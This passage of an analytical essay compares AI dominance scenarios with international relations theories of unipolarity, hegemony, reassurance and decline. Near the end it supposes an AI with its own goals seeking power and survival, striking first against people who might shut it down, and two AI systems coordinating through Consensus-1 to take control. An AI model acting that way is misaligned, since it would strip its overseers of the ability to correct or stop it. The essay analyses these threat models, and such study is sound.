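The authors have a better argument that the plan's openness would make it harder for a president to corrupt the models secretly, because the public and foreign governments could see how companies train AI and why regulators ban a technique. The authors would also accept much more private computing and even drop the ban on open models. But another reader argued that any plan that restrains its enforcers can be changed slightly to remove those restraints, and that the enforcers would always prefer the changed version. One of the authors replied, agreeing that AI tends to concentrate power, but thought that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be far better than one dictator.

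Vitalik Buterin sees an advantage in the threat to destroy data centres. Carrying it out would shut down AI for everyone, so a government couldn't use it to disable its opponents while keeping its own systems running. He is less sure that the danger justifies the plan, because if superintelligence is not close, the world would live under the restrictions for little benefit.

Buterin suggests that supporters and sceptics should agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect such events to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already ignored several events that they once called clear warning signs.

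## How the scenarios compare with theories of unipolarity and hegemony

Scholars of international relations have long asked why some states accept a much stronger state while others resist it, and why dominant states decline. They developed their theories from cases such as imperial Britain and the United States after the Cold War. Several AI scenarios assume that whoever has a large enough lead would escape the limits these powers faced.

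### Unipolarity, hegemony, empire and world state

In 2006 the United States was far stronger than any other country, but it could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) distinguishes the resources a state has from the influence it gets from them. Unipolarity describes only resources, so a unipolar world need not contain hegemony or empire, which are political relationships.

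To count as a pole, a state must have an especially large share of the world's resources and excel in every main category: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and competent institutions. In 2006 the United States had 27.5% of world output and 46% of world military spending, and Ikenberry and colleagues thought it was clearly the only pole. A lead in AI alone would not be enough, because the leader would first have to turn it into economic and military strength.

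In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro calls a world unipolar only if the strongest state cannot control everyone. Any country with nuclear weapons can still deter that state. A state that could control how all others behaved abroad would be what he calls a hegemon, and his theory would no longer apply. Most writers use "hegemony" more loosely, for a state that leads and upholds the rules, often with the consent of others. The looser meaning is more useful here because Monteiro's hegemon is close to a singleton.

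| Arrangement | What defines it | What other states can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Unipolarity | One state has far more resources than any other | Act independently, and deter the leader if they have nuclear weapons |
| Hegemony | One state leads and upholds the rules | Refuse to follow, at a cost |
| Empire | One state rules other societies | Stay independent if they are outside the empire |
| World state | One body has a legitimate monopoly on organised force | Survive as members or provinces |
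| Singleton | One decision-maker can stop any threat to its supremacy | Exist, but not mount a serious challenge |

A singleton does not have to look like a government. Bostrom points out that even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies in space were within reach. The singleton in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also fits two other rows of the table, because it is formally a world state but in practice an American empire.

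The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 doesn't qualify for even the first row. Monteiro does not count those years as unipolar, because the Soviet Union had the stronger army in Europe and Asia.

### Would other states resist the leader?

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz gave the standard reason to expect resistance to a dominant state. No authority above states protects them, so they arm or form alliances against any state that becomes too strong. After the Cold War, he expected new great powers to emerge and restore the balance. Christopher Layne's 1993 article *The Unipolar Illusion* predicted that this would happen by 2010. He pointed to France in about 1660 and Britain in about 1860, each of which faced new great powers within roughly fifty years.

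Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was stable. States balance against a leading power only if they have some hope of success, and the United States was too far ahead. Alliances are also less effective than single states, because their members have to coordinate and each would rather leave the effort to the others. Two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, which therefore worry more about their neighbours.

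Wohlforth was right that no coalition would form against the United States, and Waltz and Layne were right that a new power would rise, though it took longer than Layne expected. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, noted that the likeliest rivals had become weaker during the 1990s, as Russia declined and Japan stagnated. But China's growth has since narrowed the gap. Its economy went from a fifth the size of America's in 2006 to nearly two thirds its size by 2024.

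If one state had a large AI lead, Waltz and Layne would predict that its rivals would build their own chips and models, and that even its allies would try to depend on it less. Suppose the leader has half of the world's AI computing power and five other countries have a tenth each. Each has only a fifth of the leader's computing power. Together they could match it, but they would have to run a joint project and trust whoever controlled the resulting system. The difficulty Wohlforth sees in balancing through alliances would be severe here.

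His argument about distance works less well for AI. Past coalitions formed against France, Germany and the Soviet Union, whose armies could march into neighbouring countries. Software crosses an ocean as easily as a border, so a country with far better AI might frighten distant states as much as nearby ones. Distant states would then have more reason to balance, but perhaps much less time, because Layne's examples took about fifty years and the takeoff in many AI scenarios lasts one or two.

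A rival may not have to match the leader. A contribution to *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a debate about Brooks and Wohlforth's later work, argues that a country can influence major international decisions if it has enough technology that is "good enough". China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and is now a major chip producer. This argument supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that a follower slightly behind could still resist, but "good enough" technology would not help a follower whose weapons the leader could disable.

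Even if no state balances against the leader, the result may not be peaceful. Monteiro counts 13 years of American war in the 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years were less than 10% of the country's history but contained more than 25% of its years at war. He accepts that a unipolar world has no wars between great powers, but argues that weak states that come into conflict with the leader have no other great power to protect them. They may seek nuclear weapons, and the leader may attack to stop them.

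Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) argues that nuclear weapons can help unipolarity last, since a country with a secure arsenal is safe without catching up with the leading power. If AI left nuclear deterrence intact, his theory would suggest a long period of American or Chinese predominance, with repeated attacks on weak countries, perhaps over unlicensed data centres. If AI defeated deterrence, Russia and China would become as vulnerable as those weak countries.

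### Why others might accept the leader

Dominant states sometimes do things for others that nobody else can. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so long and deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. A stabiliser had to buy other countries' goods in a slump, lend when private investors withdrew, and rescue banks in a crisis.

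An AI leader could offer other countries protection from engineered diseases and cyberattacks, as well as access to its models. Aschenbrenner's alliance would offer similar benefits to countries that agree not to build superintelligence. But Kindleberger's leader must be willing as well as able to provide such benefits, and a project that wants every chip for its own research has a reason to provide little. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain and the White House show even allied governments only obsolete models.

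John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why a strong state might limit its own power. He studied the settlements after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A victor can dominate the losers, walk away, or join institutions that give weaker states a say. After 1945, institutions such as NATO made American power less frightening, so other countries cooperated without the United States constantly threatening them. These institutions also gave the United States a chance to keep rules it liked after its advantage shrank.

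That last benefit depends on the leader expecting to decline. A government that believed AI had made it permanently supreme would not need goodwill later. A leader might still accept limits on its power on principle, or because it was unsure of winning. Ikenberry's theory therefore makes the strongest case for restraint before a takeoff, while the leader still needs its allies' chips, money and data centres.

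### Can the leader make its restraint believable?

Rivals can't rely on the promises of a state that is growing stronger, and Patell and Guest look for ways around this problem. They point out that the state's intentions may change as its power grows, since the people who made a promise may have left office by the time it matters, or power may have changed them.

Suppose domination is worth 100 points to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 20 points, the aggressive government will break its promise and still gain 80. The penalty would have to be at least 100 points to stop it.

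Giving up 20 points now as a gesture would not reassure a rival. The aggressive government would give them up too, because it wants to avoid an attack until it is strong enough to dominate, and it would lose the points whether or not it later kept its word. In Patell and Guest's basic model, no upfront sacrifice, however large, lets a rival tell the two kinds of government apart.

Ordinary penalties for breaking a promise may be too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the country gained from it, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest suggest a one-sided version of Plan A's exposed data centres, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips abroad and the host country could seize or destroy them after an American attack. They acknowledge that the United States might capture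 the chips during the same attack, or might by then be rich enough not to mind losing them.

Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack might be more reassuring, but the owner could try to fake an attack to set them off, and an enemy could try to hide a real one. Making a weapon shut down outside a certain area is easier, since it only requires detecting the weapon's location. Delaney's idea of an AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments also has a gap, because the leader might use the AI's ordinary scientific discoveries to overthrow them.

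Congress could make a secret attack harder. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can now tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert operation, instead of the full intelligence committees. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these rules, but they also warn about careless wording. One war powers bill, which never passed, covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, whereas an AI first strike might use no soldiers and be over in a day.

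They are more hopeful about reassuring rivals who aren't sure they are in danger. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined chance is 12.5%. If the rival considers subjugation ten times as bad as a preventive war, and is sure a war would prevent subjugation, it will attack whenever the combined chance is above 10%. If reassurance persuades the rival that the United States is only 25% likely to use the advantage this way, the combined chance falls to about 6%, and the rival waits.

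This works partly because the rival doubts that AI could be decisive. If evidence of an intelligence explosion raised each of the first two chances to 90%, the overall chance would be about 20% even after the reassurance. The leader would therefore have to be more convincing as its AI improved, and would have less time to convince the rival.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In most AI scenarios, whoever builds the best system gains power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that national power has depended more on how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, than on whether it builds the best version. Wide use takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but American industry made wider use of new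 methods for producing machinery. In the 1980s Japan led in several kinds of electronics, but it did not overtake the United States, where more of the economy adopted computers.

A country with worse AI could benefit more if it used that AI more widely. For example, if one country's AI raises productivity by 50% in a fifth of its economy, output rises by 10%. If another country's AI raises productivity by only 30%, but in three fifths of its economy, output rises by 18%.

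*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security experts, reports that many of these experts also considered adoption decisive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, said that AI's military impact depended mainly on how well the armed forces absorbed it. OpenAI profits from wide adoption of AI, but most of the interviewees worked elsewhere.

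The paper proposes measuring how long a government would need to put the nation's computers to work in an emergency. A country with more chips could be slower to do this than a rival whose army already used AI every day. Similarly, even if an American company has the best model, that model may do little for an American general who isn't allowed to use it.

Superintelligence could weaken Ding's argument, because AI systems might do the work of engineers whose training used to take decades. They could redesign a factory and write its software, but they would still need the owner's permission and new machinery. The change could also be slow, as it was with electricity. Factories first used electric motors as a direct replacement for steam power and took much longer to reorganise around them.

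Pruet and colleagues also describe a case in which wide adoption would matter less. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have begun its first deployment, and the science would already be fifty years past the point expected at the end of that submarine's life. The country that achieved this would need new sensors and ships, but it wouldn't need to adopt AI throughout its economy. Ding's theory is therefore a strong reason to doubt that having the best model brings lasting economic dominance, but a weaker reason to doubt that it brings a sudden military advantage.

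### From anarchy to hierarchy

International relations scholars call the world of states anarchic because no authority rules over it, even when it is orderly. According to John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism, this leads great powers to seek as much power as they can, since none can be sure what the others intend. He thinks no state can dominate the whole world, except one with clear nuclear superiority, mainly because it is so hard to send armies across oceans. AI that could disarm every other country would probably be a similar exception.

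Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI and global hegemony in a 2019 book chapter. Rendall and colleagues cite him for the idea that superintelligence could take the world from anarchy to hierarchy, with one state at the top. They add that the AI itself could take the top position if people lost control of it.

If offensive realism is right, a leader will use its advantage and no rival should believe its assurances. But governments' behaviour so far fits the theory poorly. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Under the theory, a state that expected AI to decide who ruled the world should not sell its main rival the means to build it. Perhaps officials don't believe in superintelligence, or perhaps chip sales matter more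 to them for now, but those beliefs and priorities could change quickly.

Alexander Wendt described a different route out of anarchy in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He argued that individuals and states want others to recognise them as equals, and will keep fighting until others do. As war becomes more destructive, states have more reason to settle this struggle by creating a common authority with a monopoly on legitimate force. He guessed that a world state would take one or two centuries to form. He thought a world empire would not last, because its subjects would keep demanding recognition.

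Bostrom also expects a singleton eventually, partly because people have formed ever larger groups since they lived in hunter-gatherer bands. Unlike Wendt, he thinks a bad one might last forever. Which of them is right depends on whether rulers need their subjects. Wendt's mechanism works if people can make life difficult for those who refuse to recognise them. If machines did all the work and policing, people could keep demanding recognition and never get it.

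Daniel Deudney has long argued that people are unsafe both under anarchy and under an unchecked ruler, and that republics try to avoid both by dividing power. In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), he and Devanshu Singh apply this constitutional tradition to controlling superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote their remark that such an AI would have powers people have "traditionally ascribed to gods and God". This is a serious problem for any constitution, because courts rely on other people to enforce their rulings, and it might be impossible to enforce one against a superintelligent system. The limits would have to be part of the system, or of the institutions that decide whether to build it, before it became that powerful.

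### Would AI remove the causes of decline?

People have claimed before that technology had removed the obstacles to ruling the world. Hans Morgenthau wrote in the 1967 edition of *Politics Among Nations* that modern weapons, transport and communications made it technically possible to conquer the world and keep it conquered, which ancient empires could not do. Nobody has done so, largely because more than one state had the technology. To do so, an AI project would need better technology that its rivals couldn't get.

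Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) explains why dominant states struggle to keep their advantage. A state expands until further expansion costs more than it brings in. The costs of defending its position then keep rising, while its citizens consume more, its economy slows and other countries learn its methods.

AI could reduce some of these costs. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States spent nearly 10% of its output on the military between 1950 and 1970, and about 4% in 2006. If its economy grew tenfold, the same forces would cost about 0.4% of output. Robots could also replace garrisons and officials. However, a state that wanted to keep superintelligence to itself would have to monitor computers all over the world indefinitely, which earlier hegemons did not attempt. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually allow superintelligence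 to be built on widely available hardware. The number of places to monitor would then keep growing.

The scenarios assume away the spread of technology more often than any other cause of decline. Aschenbrenner's alliance promises peaceful benefits to other countries, which would also learn a good deal from them. *AI 2027* handles this problem better, because the treaty-enforcing chips in its slowdown ending would stop a rival from using what it learned. Without such a barrier, AI might even help knowledge spread. Pruet and colleagues observe that a good enough AI could rediscover a secret algorithm or a trick of weapons physics without stealing anything.

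Rising consumption may contribute less to decline if machines do most of the work, since machines don't need higher wages. But voters and the machines' owners might still want to consume more. Slowing growth largely depends on the previous cause of decline, imitation, since an AI economy outgrows others only until they copy it.

A dominant country can also lose interest in staying dominant. Wohlforth thought the main threat to American predominance was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs. An American government with a huge AI lead might share the technology, or lose an election to a party that wanted to. Scenarios rule this out only by moving the decision from voters to a small group or to AI systems with fixed instructions. If elections continue and still matter, calling the lead permanent means assuming that voters will never change their minds.

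Decline in Gilpin's sense is relative to other states. Spain could grow richer and still lose its position because England and France grew faster. A singleton has no rival to lose its position to, however badly it stagnates. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies to reduce the danger of stagnation. AI dominance would therefore differ in kind from earlier hegemony if it eliminated every possible competitor, but a lead that left other states able to develop AI would remain exposed to most of the causes of decline that earlier hegemons faced.

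### When the dominant actor is not a state

A company has no territory or citizens of its own and usually depends on a government for protection. The East India Company came closest to being an exception. In the early nineteenth century it governed much of India and had an army of more than 200,000 men. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, and the British government took over its territory in 1858. That process took 85 years, but a government might have less than a year to gain control of an AI company that pulled ahead during a takeoff.

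Foreign governments may not distinguish between a company and its home state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Other states could therefore start balancing against the United States because of something a company did without the US government's knowledge.

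Companies also influence what governments fear. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, which knows more about AI than officials do and gains from competitive policies. Waltz's theory leaves this out because it explains a state's behaviour by the distribution of power among states. If companies have exaggerated China's ambitions, the United States could start a race that the actual balance of power did not require.

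Theories of reassurance are harder to apply if a committee of ten people controls the leading AI. These theories assume that a government fears being penalized by voters, Congress or its allies if it breaks a promise, but the committee's members might fear only each other. A rival would also have to work out whose promises counted. For example, a president might sincerely promise to respect China's independence while a chief executive could still change the AI's instructions.

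Theories about states may apply better to an AI with its own goals than to a company. Waltz argued that states must put their own survival first. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the argument that an AI would want power and survival because both help with almost any goal. People might try to shut the AI down out of fear, and it might act first because it expected them to, even if both sides would have preferred to cooperate.

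The comparison fails in other ways. An AI could copy itself and would not need taxpayers or soldiers, so the burdens that wore down past empires might hardly affect it. It might also be able to make binding promises, which states can't. Realist theories assume that nobody can enforce an agreement between great powers. The two AI systems in *AI 2027* solve this problem with Consensus-1, and they do so in far less time than the century or two that Wendt allowed for a world state to form.
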